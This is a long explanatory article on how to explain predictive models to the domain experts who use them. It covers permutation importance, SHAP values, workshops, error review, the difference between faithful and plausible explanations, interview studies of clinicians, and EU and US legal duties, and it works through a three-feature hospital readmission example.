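# Explaining a trained model to the experts who rely on it: feature importance, workshops and error review

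## A trained model, the experts who rely on it, and three ways of explaining it

A trained predictive model is a computer program that estimates something unknown about a case from facts already on record. A bank's model estimates whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a hospital's model estimates whether a patient about to go home will return within a month. Each fact the model receives, such as a patient's age or a laboratory value, is called a feature. Developers choose only the general form of the rule that turns features into an estimate. This form contains many adjustable numbers, and a training algorithm changes them until the estimates fit a large set of past cases with known outcomes.

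A trained model is deployed once people use its outputs in real decisions. Many of these people are domain experts, professionals who know the subject of the predictions, such as medicine, credit or computer networks, but usually not machine learning. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of American hospitals ran predictive models inside their electronic health record in 2024, most often to estimate risks for inpatients. About half of the hospitals answered the survey behind this figure. Four in five of the hospitals with such models had one from the vendor of their record system, so the doctor who reads the output often works for a different organisation from the people who trained the model.

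### What the expert sees

Experts usually see a model's output as a score. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a readmission model in 2017. *Learning from the Adoption of a Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool*, by Sperber, Gao and colleagues, reports that staff see a number from 0 to 100 in the patient's record, with a red, yellow or green code. The model computes the number from features such as age, laboratory values, diagnoses, medications and earlier use of health care.

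RWJBarnabas Health's *Unplanned Readmission Risk Stratification Tool*, a guidance sheet for staff, shows how another American hospital group interprets scores from a model by the same vendor. Patients who score 41 or more are coded red, those who score 23 to 40 yellow, and those who score 15 to 22 green. In the group's own past data, about half of red patients, about a third of yellow patients and a quarter of green patients were readmitted. The sheet also lists tasks for staff, such as having case managers confirm that home care will start within 48 hours for a high-risk patient. It doesn't explain why a particular patient is coded red.

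A physical therapist at Duke told Sperber and colleagues that it would help to learn more about "what's contributing to the score" and whether any of it related to discharge. Such explanations could be of practical use, because a score can be accurate enough to consider but not accurate enough to follow on its own. *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions* summarises a study in which Nguyen and colleagues compared clinicians with a readmission model on 1,183 hospital stays in Dallas. Both ranked patients about equally well, at 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ordering. Their predictions agreed only modestly, as the clinicians' tended to be low and the model's high, and a statistical combination of the two reached 0.70. A clinician who sees the score may not be able to combine it with her own judgment as well as the statistical method did,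 but an explanation might help.

### Why the developers often cannot supply the reasons

Experts who want to understand a model can ask the people who built it, and sometimes this works. If the model is a short list of if-then rules, or a sum of a few terms, people can follow its calculation, and the model is called inherently interpretable. A neural network instead passes the features through many layers of multiplications by learned numbers. Christoph Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his handbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that a single prediction can take millions of these multiplications, which no person can follow.

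Some models are hard to explain because their workings are secret, but a model can be hard to explain even when its workings are fully disclosed. *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, by Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar, notes that writing out everything a network computes does not necessarily make it interpretable, because people want to understand the cause of a prediction. The developers know the training data, the form of the model and its error rate on test cases, but these facts don't explain why this patient scored 28 and the next one 14.

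In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025) followed a team in Trondheim, Norway, whose network estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team had two specialists in explanation methods and advice from two of the data scientists who had trained the network. It was still very hard to work out which patterns the network had learned, and the methods the researchers tried did not give the clinicians a satisfactory explanation.

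Developers in this position use post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. Many such methods change the inputs, record how the output changes, and summarise the result, without examining the model's internals. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over many cases, and a local explanation concerns one prediction. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes the same distinction in medical practice, where a doctor can explain how a disease works in general and can also justify one patient's diagnosis from her symptoms and test results.

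### Feature importance, workshops and error review

Feature-importance analysis gives each feature a number for how much it mattered. Global importance covers many cases at once. In the hospital-wide readmission models of *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records*, diagnoses accounted for 18.4% of total importance, earlier use of health care for 7.8% and demographics for 2.5%. Local importance is usually shown as a chart for one patient. In *Machine learning-based prediction model for 30-day readmission risk in elderly patients*, the chart starts from the model's expected output and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature to reach that patient's risk. The chart is made with SHAP, a family of techniques for computing Shapley values, which give each feature a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Imrie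 and colleagues observe that medicine has adopted few other kinds of explanation.

A list of the most important features is appealing partly because a strange feature near the top is easy to notice. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit turned out to be a strong predictor. Such visits predict death well only while priests keep the same habits. A pattern like this, which works in the training data for reasons that will not hold in use, is called a shortcut.

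A workshop brings the experts together with people who understand the model to examine its outputs. Alattal and colleagues report on four workshops of an expert group convened by the British medicines regulator. After a short tutorial, clinicians, regulators and data scientists examined models of heart attack risk. They saw global rankings of the features and local charts for two patients, one of whom the model had wrongly marked as high risk. The data scientists thought the charts were simple, but the clinicians objected that reading them would take too long in a busy clinic.

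Developers may learn more from such meetings than the experts do. The Trondheim team met the clinicians after each of nine test infants, and Sporsem and colleagues found that the clinicians wanted to check the prediction against their own assessment, for which a simple graph of predictions worked well. The three workshops at Duke dealt with why use of the score had declined, and showed that case managers had learned what sort of patient the score marks red and now looked for those characteristics without waiting for the colour.

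Error review starts with cases where the model's prediction didn't match the outcome. Reviewers sort these cases into kinds and look for a kind with more than its share of mistakes. They mainly use the subgroup error rate, which is the share of wrong predictions among cases of one kind, such as patients over 80. Mistakes are harder to define for a risk score, because a patient with a 28% risk staying well at home doesn't make the score wrong. Reviewers can set a cut-off and count the patients who end up on the wrong side of it, or compare a group's average score with the share of the group that returned to hospital.

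Single cases are also instructive. Molnar suggests taking the prediction with the worst error and asking whether the case was hard, the model was poor or the record was mislabelled. One example is the patient whom the model wrongly flagged, with 97% confidence, in the British workshops. The local chart highlighted an age above 75, atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and a past stroke, all clinically valid reasons for concern.

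Chang and colleagues found that 82% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated at least some of them for accuracy, though an overall accuracy figure does not show which patients a model gets wrong. Error review is also limited, because it can find only the mistakes that appear in the available cases. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Molnar's handbook, lists several models that relied on shortcuts that did not lower their test results, including a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

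### A readmission model small enough to check by hand

Suppose that a hospital scores the risk of readmission from three yes-or-no features. A is 1 if the patient had another admission in the past six months, B is 1 if her blood creatinine is high, and C is 1 if her blood urea is high; otherwise each is 0. Creatinine and urea are both waste products that the kidneys clear, so they tend to rise and fall together, which makes them correlated features. Take the extreme case, in which B and C agree in every patient on record. A and B are independent of each other, and each is present in half the patients. The score, in percentage points, is

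f = 10 + 8A + 4B + 6AB

| Recent admission (A) | High creatinine (B) | High urea (C) | Share of patients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | one quarter | 10 |
| yes | no | no | one quarter | 18 |
| no | yes | yes | one quarter | 14 |
| yes | yes | yes | one quarter | 28 |

The average score is (10 + 18 + 14 + 28) / 4 = 17.5. A patient with all three features scores 28, so a local explanation that starts from the average has to account for the 10.5-point difference. A recent admission alone adds 8 points to the base of 10 and high creatinine alone adds 4, but together they add 18. The extra 6 points come from the combination, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide them among the features.

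The model never uses urea, because C does not appear in its formula. Yet a different model, 10 + 8A + 4C + 6AC, would give every patient on record the same score. The two models would give different scores only for a new kind of patient, such as one with a recent admission whose urea is high from dehydration but whose creatinine is normal. The hospital's model would score her 18 and the other model 28.

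In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have one without the other. A kidney specialist who is told that high urea raised the patient's score would find that explanation plausible, but it is false of this model. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending and mistakes its explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information.

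If a model has only three features, anyone can check whether an explanation is faithful by looking at the formula, but nobody can do this for a large network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers have only indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary from one task or model to the next.

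### Four views and two questions

People can accept all of this and still disagree about what to give the expert. Some would give her importance scores, which address the question she is likely to ask about the patient in front of her. Others prefer workshops, where she can question the developers and they can find out what she needs. Advocates of tests and error review think a record of where the model succeeds and fails is more useful than an account of its reasons. Abgrall and colleagues, who argue both sides, point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose argument Jacovi and Goldberg discuss, prefers models that people can understand directly to explanations of opaque ones.

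These views differ on whether the explanations are faithful and whether they help. For a deployed model, helping means supporting appropriate reliance, where the expert follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Neither property guarantees the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached its answers.

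## What an explanation must do to be adequate

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what its reader will do with it. A discharge nurse, a hospital committee, a developer and a patient may all ask about the same readmission model, and an answer that helps one can be useless to the rest. The nurse wants to judge one case, the committee has to decide whether to use the model at all, the developer wants to find a fault, and the patient wants someone to be accountable for a decision that affects her.

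### What each purpose requires

Suppose the nurse has to decide whether a patient needs home care. The patient has a recent admission and high creatinine, and scores 28. An explanation lets the nurse check the score against what she knows. If she learns that high creatinine raised the score from 18 to 28, she can look up when the laboratory took the sample. It may date from the night of admission, and if the patient's kidneys have recovered since then, 18 may be the better estimate. She also needs to know which features the model receives. The patient lives alone, and the model receives nothing about the patient's home, so she can raise her own estimate to account for that. Raising it for the recent admission as well would count the admission twice, because the score already includes it.

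A committee deciding whether to use the model is choosing for thousands of patients, so the reasons behind one patient's score are little help. It needs to know how many of the patients who score 28 return, whether this holds in its own hospital, and for which patients the scores are wrong. RWJBarnabas Health's guidance sheet gives staff a rough version of this information for each colour. A global explanation adds information that past outcomes don't contain, such as whether the example model uses creatinine or urea. A committee that knows it uses creatinine can foresee that high urea from dehydration will not raise a patient's score, and can ask the hospital's kidney specialists whether it should.

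To help experts find faults, an explanation must be accurate about the model even where the model looks foolish. An explanation adjusted to look medically sensible would hide the fault. Suppose that the hospital's software enters creatinine as normal whenever nobody has ordered the test. An untested patient with a recent admission and failing kidneys then scores 18 instead of 28. Error review could reveal that patients without a blood test return more often than their scores imply. An explanation of one score could reveal why, because a doctor who reads that normal creatinine kept the score low, and who knows that nobody took blood, will see the mistake.

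The patient in this example is also owed an explanation. Suppose the hospital arranges home visits only for patients who score 23 or more, and she scores too low to get them. She needs to know that a score decided this, which facts about her went into it, and what would have changed the result. The model's overall accuracy is of little use to her. If the hospital tells her that a high creatinine result would have raised her score to 28, enough to get the visits, she can reply that nobody tested her blood.

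Some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the examples of postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. People accept the outputs of such systems either because errors have no serious consequences or because the systems have been studied and used long enough to be trusted. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanation to what they call incompleteness, which means that people cannot write down everything they want from a system and so cannot test for all of it. This differs from uncertainty, which people can measure. In one of their examples, a clinical system aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment. A readmission model could have the same problem if the hospital wanted to prevent avoidable returns but the developers had trained the model on all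 returns. A list of what drives the scores might expose this difference even if the error rate were low. The argument is weaker where a hospital can name and measure what it cares about, so some people would rather put the effort into better tests.

### Why this score rather than another

Even for one patient, the question "why did she score 28?" is incomplete because it doesn't say what 28 is being compared with. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things. Its first finding is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another (the "foil"). In a hypothetical example, a program labels a picture of a small animal as a spider, and a user asks why it did not choose "beetle". The program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Spiders and beetles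 also differ in their eyes and wings, but one difference is enough to answer the question.

People often leave the foil unspoken. The nurse may be comparing her patient, who scores 28, with one who had the same recent admission but normal creatinine and scores 18. The answer is then the high creatinine, which adds 10 points. Or she may be thinking of a patient with the same creatinine but no recent admission, who scores 14. The answer is then the admission, which adds 14 points. These differences total 24 points, although her patient is only 18 points above the base score of 10, because both include the 6 points that come from having high creatinine and a recent admission together. The two answers are consistent because they address different questions, and neither requires dividing the 6 points between the features.

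*Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper on the same research, adds the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that a question with a foil is often easier to answer, because the explainer has to understand only the difference between two cases, not all the causes. But the explainer has to find out what the foil is. A SHAP chart always uses the average prediction as its foil. In the example, no patient scores the average of 17.5, and a nurse is unlikely to have had it in mind.

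Miller draws three further conclusions from the survey. People expect an explainer to select one or two causes rather than list them all, they find causes more satisfying than statistics, and they treat explanation as a conversation in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes. The preference for causes makes predictive models harder to explain. If the nurse hears that patients with high creatinine return more often, she may well ask why, but the model can be used to explain only the score, not the readmissions. A treatment that brought creatinine back to normal would lower the score by 10 points whether or not it kept the patient out of hospital.

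Miller's survey describes what people accept as explanations in everyday life, and he notes that biases influence which causes they select. An explainer could follow the survey closely by giving the nurse the two causes she was most likely to find convincing, and still leave out the entry that exposed a fault. So an explanation that satisfies people still needs a separate check on whether it is true.

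### Four standards and how to test them

Someone evaluating an explanation might check whether it is faithful to the model, whether its reader understands it, whether an expert finds it plausible, and whether it leads to better decisions, each of which needs its own test.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that experts' opinions should play no part in testing whether an explanation is faithful. If people could see whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Testers should not reward an explanation for pointing to the right answer either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction will point to the wrong reasons. They can change the features that an explanation names and watch the output. In one version of this test, called erasure, they delete the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and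 expect the prediction to change. In the readmission example, a tester can take the patient who scores 28 and set her urea to normal. The score stays at 28, so an explanation that credits urea fails. Setting her creatinine to normal lowers the score to 18.

Other tests assume that two models make the same predictions only if they use the same reasoning process, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not defend. On this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The result depends on which cases the tester chooses. In the readmission example, a tester who used only the patients on record would demand the same explanation for the creatinine model and the urea model, although their predictions would differ for a dehydrated patient. Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so they want researchers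 to establish for which models, tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough to use.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two ways to test whether a reader comprehends an explanation. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. Neither test depends on whether the model was right. The results can be hard to interpret, because a wrong answer may come from a reader's misunderstanding or from an explanation that misrepresents the model. Suppose an explanation gives a base score of 10, plus 8 points for a recent admission and 4 for high creatinine. A careful reader will predict 22 for a patient with both, but the model's score is 28. She understood the explanation, but it left out the 6 points the model adds for the combination.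 Jacovi and Goldberg list the same exercise among the tests of faithfulness. To tell whether comprehension or faithfulness has failed, a tester must also ask readers what the explanation itself implies.

Plausibility is the easiest of the four to measure. A tester can show experts pairs of explanations and ask which is better, or compare an explanation with the reasons experts give for the same case. Both methods measure agreement with what experts already believe. Agreement is reassuring if the explanation is also faithful, but if the model relies on a shortcut, a high plausibility rating means the explanation has hidden the shortcut.

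Finding out whether an explanation improves decisions requires comparing the decisions experts make with and without it. In the readmission case, that would mean comparing which patients received home care and what happened to them afterwards. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person helps with the same task.

An explanation can meet some of these standards and fail others. The claim that high urea raised the score is clear and plausible but unfaithful. A printout of every learned number in a neural network is faithful but incomprehensible. For the intensive-care model that Abgrall and colleagues describe, an explanation that names the priest's visit is faithful and simple but medically absurd, and its absurdity makes it valuable to someone looking for faults. Even a faithful, clear and plausible explanation can make a decision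 worse. A nurse who has already raised her estimate because of a recent admission may see the admission at the top of the list and take it as independent confirmation, although she and the model have relied on the same fact.

How much each standard matters depends on which of the four purposes the explanation serves. A developer looking for faults needs a faithful explanation and can spend an afternoon understanding it, but a clinician at the bedside can't use one that takes that long. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that time pressure and the reader's expertise help determine which tasks are similar, and they want researchers to build a large table of methods and real tasks to find out which factors matter.

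Doshi-Velez and Kim rank evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation has real experts do the real task or a shortened version of it, which gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do, such as forward simulation, and suits general questions, such as what kind of explanation people grasp quickly. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in. Researchers often skip those experiments. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) cites a review by Saarela and Podgorelec of 512 articles on explanation methods, in which almost 60% contained no evaluation and only 8% contained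 a qualitative evaluation with domain experts.

### What clinicians ask for

Another way to set a standard is to ask the experts. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were still in specialist training. In interviews lasting 45 to 60 minutes, each clinician imagined a case in which they disagreed with a model. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians imagined a patient who looked well but whom the model ranked as urgent.

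The clinicians saw explanation mainly as a way to justify their own decisions, for instance to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which features influenced predictions, both for the patient in front of them and across all patients, so that they could check these against their own judgment. They did not like being shown similar past patients, another common form of explanation, when time was short. They were ready to accept an inaccurate model if someone could explain where and why it fell short, for example because it lacked part of a patient's history. They also wanted to know how certain each prediction was, and suggested that a tool could withhold predictions when certainty was low, because staff already receive too many alarms.

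A clinician who asks how certain a prediction is needs a probability, because she has to decide whether to act on the prediction. This does not contradict Miller's view that probabilities matter little in explanations, since he is describing what people accept as the reason something happened.

Tonekaboni and colleagues also found that clinicians' continued use of a tool depended on whether it kept agreeing with what they saw in their patients. This is understandable, but it is close to a test of plausibility. A tool is most useful when it is right and the clinician is wrong, which will rarely happen if she keeps only the tools that agree with her.

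Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands, in interviews of about 30 minutes. The clinicians had two to 30 years of experience in fields including general practice, surgery, radiology and obstetrics. Each received a sheet that explained the same small example in three ways: a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual explanation (the smallest change to the input that would change the prediction), and a short set of weighted rules that people could follow directly.

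Most interviewees preferred the importance scores because they could take them in at a glance, but this simplicity made some of them suspicious. One called such scores almost "not believable" for a complex decision, and another asked whether it was "really then that simple". Counterfactuals took longer to understand, and one clinician objected that they drew attention away from the real patient to an imaginary one among endless possibilities. Another question in the interviews was whether a change that alters the prediction would alter anything in reality. Rules seemed more believable and gave a sense of control, though two clinicians thought a long list would be too complicated to use on the spot.

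About half of the group said, without being asked, that they wanted to know which data the developers had used and how they had validated the model. Three of the eight who discussed trust said they automatically trust a device once it has been tested and certified, much as they trust laboratory results without knowing how the equipment works. One clinician distinguished trust from responsibility, and wondered how she or a colleague could feel comfortable taking responsibility for a decision "when it's not your own thought". An explanation might address that worry, which certification would not, if it gave her reasons she could examine and accept as her own.

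These two studies interviewed 21 clinicians in total. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose people who already knew about machine-learning tools. Röber and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and acknowledge that people with strong opinions were more likely to agree to an interview. In both studies, the clinicians responded to imagined tools or a toy example. The interviews are good evidence of what clinicians expect to find useful, but a preference for importance scores is not evidence that the scores are faithful or improve care.

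An expert's needs may also depend on whom she is talking to. In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) asked experienced paediatricians to rate the importance of 20 kinds of information about a diagnosis, including the evidence against it, the alternatives, and the system's performance on similar cases. The paediatricians rated each item for seven situations, such as explaining a diagnosis to a colleague who disagreed, explaining it to a parent who agreed, and receiving an explanation from a system that contradicted them. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues reason that a clinician who disagrees with a system especially needs information that locates the source of the disagreement.

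According to Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, engineers handing over a model tend to deliver a ranked list of influential features and believe that they have explained the model. The people who must make decisions then ask questions that the ranking does not answer: why one feature outranks another, how the prediction would change after a step they could actually take, and whether the data are reliable in all conditions.

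### What the law requires

Legal duties depend on who receives the explanation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes the provider that develops a system from the deployer that uses it, such as a hospital or bank. Article 13 requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers' instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people, but they must include information for explaining the output only "where applicable". Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remember that people tend to rely too much on automatic outputs, and overrule the system. Neither article prescribes importance scores or any other method,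 and much of what they require relates to the committee's decision about whether and when to use the model.

Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation when a deployer relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but could do so without describing the model's calculation in any detail. The right covers systems in the fields listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, but not software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. So a refused loan applicant may have a right to an explanation that a patient with a low readmission score lacks.

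Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the part that includes Articles 13 and 14. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027).

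It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in a different chapter, and another firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before December 2027.

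The duties may also become lighter for medical devices. A new paragraph in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the European Commission to limit specific requirements, including those of Articles 13 and 14, where product-safety law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to settle the details.

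People in the European Union already have a related right under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. If a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing, they can demand meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that an explanation would reveal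 trade secrets, it had to submit the information to the authority or court, which would weigh the interests on both sides.

In the terms used above, the judges asked for faithfulness, since the explanation must describe what the firm did, and for comprehension by a lay person. Their suggestion about different data is close to Miller's question with a foil. The right is limited to solely automated decisions, so it does not cover a nurse who weighs a readmission score with everything else she knows, because she makes the decision herself. A hospital that refused home visits to everyone scoring below 23 would have a harder time arguing that its staff made the decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

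American lenders have a more specific duty. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. In practice, lenders usually give up to four reasons.

For health professionals in the United States, the main test comes from medical device law. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a device. One condition is that the developer intends health professionals to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which applies the test, last revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The agency looks for a plain-language account of the software's logic or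 methods, the data behind it and the results of its validation. The "basis" therefore covers more than the calculation for one patient, and a SHAP chart alone would be unlikely to supply it. In the 2022 edition of the guidance, the agency also reasoned that a professional facing an urgent decision has no time for such a review. This would count against the cardiac arrest alarm that Tonekaboni and colleagues described, however well its developers explained it. Software that fails the test can still be sold if its developer meets the rules for medical devices.

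| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The deployer and the staff who oversee the system | How to interpret outputs, the system's limits, how to overrule it | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Doubtful before December 2027 |
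| General Data Protection Regulation, as read in C-203/22 | The person affected by a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | Applies now |
| US Regulation B | The unsuccessful credit applicant | The specific principal reasons | Applies now |
| US device law, with FDA guidance | The health professional | The basis for a recommendation | Applies now, as a condition of exemption |

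Professionals need information before the decision, while they can still overrule the model, and most of it concerns how the model performs in general. The person affected usually receives an explanation afterwards, about her own case, so that she can correct a fact or contest the result. The professional often has to be well informed for that explanation to be adequate. A credit officer who knows only that an applicant scored too low cannot tell the applicant which facts counted against her. A nurse who doesn't know that the software enters missing blood tests as normal will repeat that error when giving the patient reasons for the result.

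## The case for feature importance

The nurse could catch the missing blood test if someone told her that a normal creatinine result had kept the score low. Advocates of feature importance generalize from cases like hers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that people usually know a good deal about their own field and can use that knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons for it.

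An accuracy test does not draw on experts' knowledge, and it can miss flaws in the data because the test cases often come from the same records as the training cases. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome. A model that used the ID number would do well in testing and then fail on new patients. Its predictions alone would give little sign of the problem, but a doctor who saw "patient ID" in a list of reasons would recognise it at once.

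The argument works only if the list describes the model accurately. Defenders of importance scores think it can, as long as people choose a method that fits their question. "How much did this feature matter?" can mean several things, and each of the main methods defines one of them precisely.

### Shuffling one feature

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature no longer carries any information. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001, and *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for computing importance scores, gives its standard form. An analyst measures the model's error on a set of test cases, then shuffles the values of one feature among them. If that feature is creatinine, each patient's record gets another patient's creatinine result and otherwise stays the same. The model scores the altered records, and the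 increase in error is the feature's importance. The analyst doesn't have to retrain the model, so the calculation takes little computing time.

In the readmission example, an ideal model's score would equal the true expected risk, so 28% of the patients who score 28 would return to hospital. Error is the average squared difference between score and outcome, with each return counted as 100 and each non-return as 0. Even the ideal model would have an error of 1,399, because a risk of 28% does not identify which patients will return.

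Shuffling the recent-admission feature gives half the patients a wrong value. A wrong value moves a patient's score by 8 points if her creatinine is normal, which adds 64 to her expected squared error, and by 14 points if it is high, which adds 196. The average increase is 130, but only half the patients have a wrong value, so the error rises by 65. A wrong creatinine value moves the score by 4 or 10 points, so shuffling creatinine raises the error by half the average of 16 and 100, which is 29. Shuffling urea changes no score, so its importance is 0.

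A kidney specialist who had assumed that urea raised the scores would learn from its importance of zero that the model ignores it. But the method doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the score, and it doesn't describe individual patients. When features are correlated, shuffling also creates patients unlike any on record.

### How precise the scores are

An importance score is an estimate from a limited number of cases, and a different set of patients would give a different number. Suppose the hospital tests its model on 1,000 patients and shuffles creatinine once. The true importance is 29, but a 95% confidence interval would typically run from about 2 to 56. Repeating the shuffle many times and averaging the results removes the noise from shuffling and narrows the interval to about 10 to 48. Narrowing it further would require more patients. A committee that saw only a bar chart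 of the two scores might treat the order of the features as settled when the data barely supported it.

Burk and colleagues distinguish three things that an importance score might describe. It can describe one trained model, which is what a hospital needs when it checks a product it has bought. It can describe a learning method, including how much its models would vary with different training patients. Or it can describe the real relationship between the features and the outcome, which interests medical researchers. An interval like the one for creatinine applies only to the one trained model.

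To describe the learning method, analysts split the data many times, train a new model on one part of each split and measure importance on the rest. Because the training sets overlap, the results are not independent, and an ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow. The software Burk and colleagues describe applies a correction Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003. The paper cites a recommendation to use 25 splits, each with 90% of the data for training. With those settings, the correction makes the interval almost twice as wide.

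Testing many features also risks false positives. Among 100 useless features, about five will appear important by chance in a test at the usual 5% level. For exploratory work, Burk and colleagues suggest limiting the expected share of false positives among the features declared important. If a false positive would have serious consequences, they recommend a stricter correction that limits the chance of even one.

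The software also offers a method that removes a feature, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy drops. In the readmission example, retraining without creatinine would not reduce accuracy, because the new model could use urea instead. The hospital's current model relies on creatinine, but a manager deciding which blood tests to pay for needs to know that a retrained model could predict readmissions equally well without it.

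### Dividing one patient's score among its features

The nurse wants to know why the model made its prediction for the patient in front of her. The most common way to answer her comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied his solution to models in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and called the result SHAP. It treats the features as the players and the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction as the winnings.

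We can work out the Shapley values for the patient who scores 28 by learning her features one at a time. Before we know anything about her, the best guess at her score is the average of 17.5. If we know only that she was recently admitted, she could be one of the patients who score 18 or one of those who score 28, so the expected score is 23. If we know only that her creatinine is high, the expected score is the average of 14 and 28, which is 21. Once we know both, it is 28. The credit each feature receives depends on which one we learn first, so its Shapley value is the average over both orders.

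| Order in which the features become known | Recent admission adds | High creatinine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Admission, then creatinine | 5.5 (from 17.5 to 23) | 5 (from 23 to 28) |
| Creatinine, then admission | 7 (from 21 to 28) | 3.5 (from 17.5 to 21) |
| Average | 6.25 | 4.25 |

The two averages add up to 10.5, the gap between 28 and 17.5. The admission accounts for 5.5 points when it is learned first, and the creatinine accounts for 3.5 when it is learned first. The remaining 1.5 points appear only when both are known, and the method splits them equally.

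For a model with n features, the general formula for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

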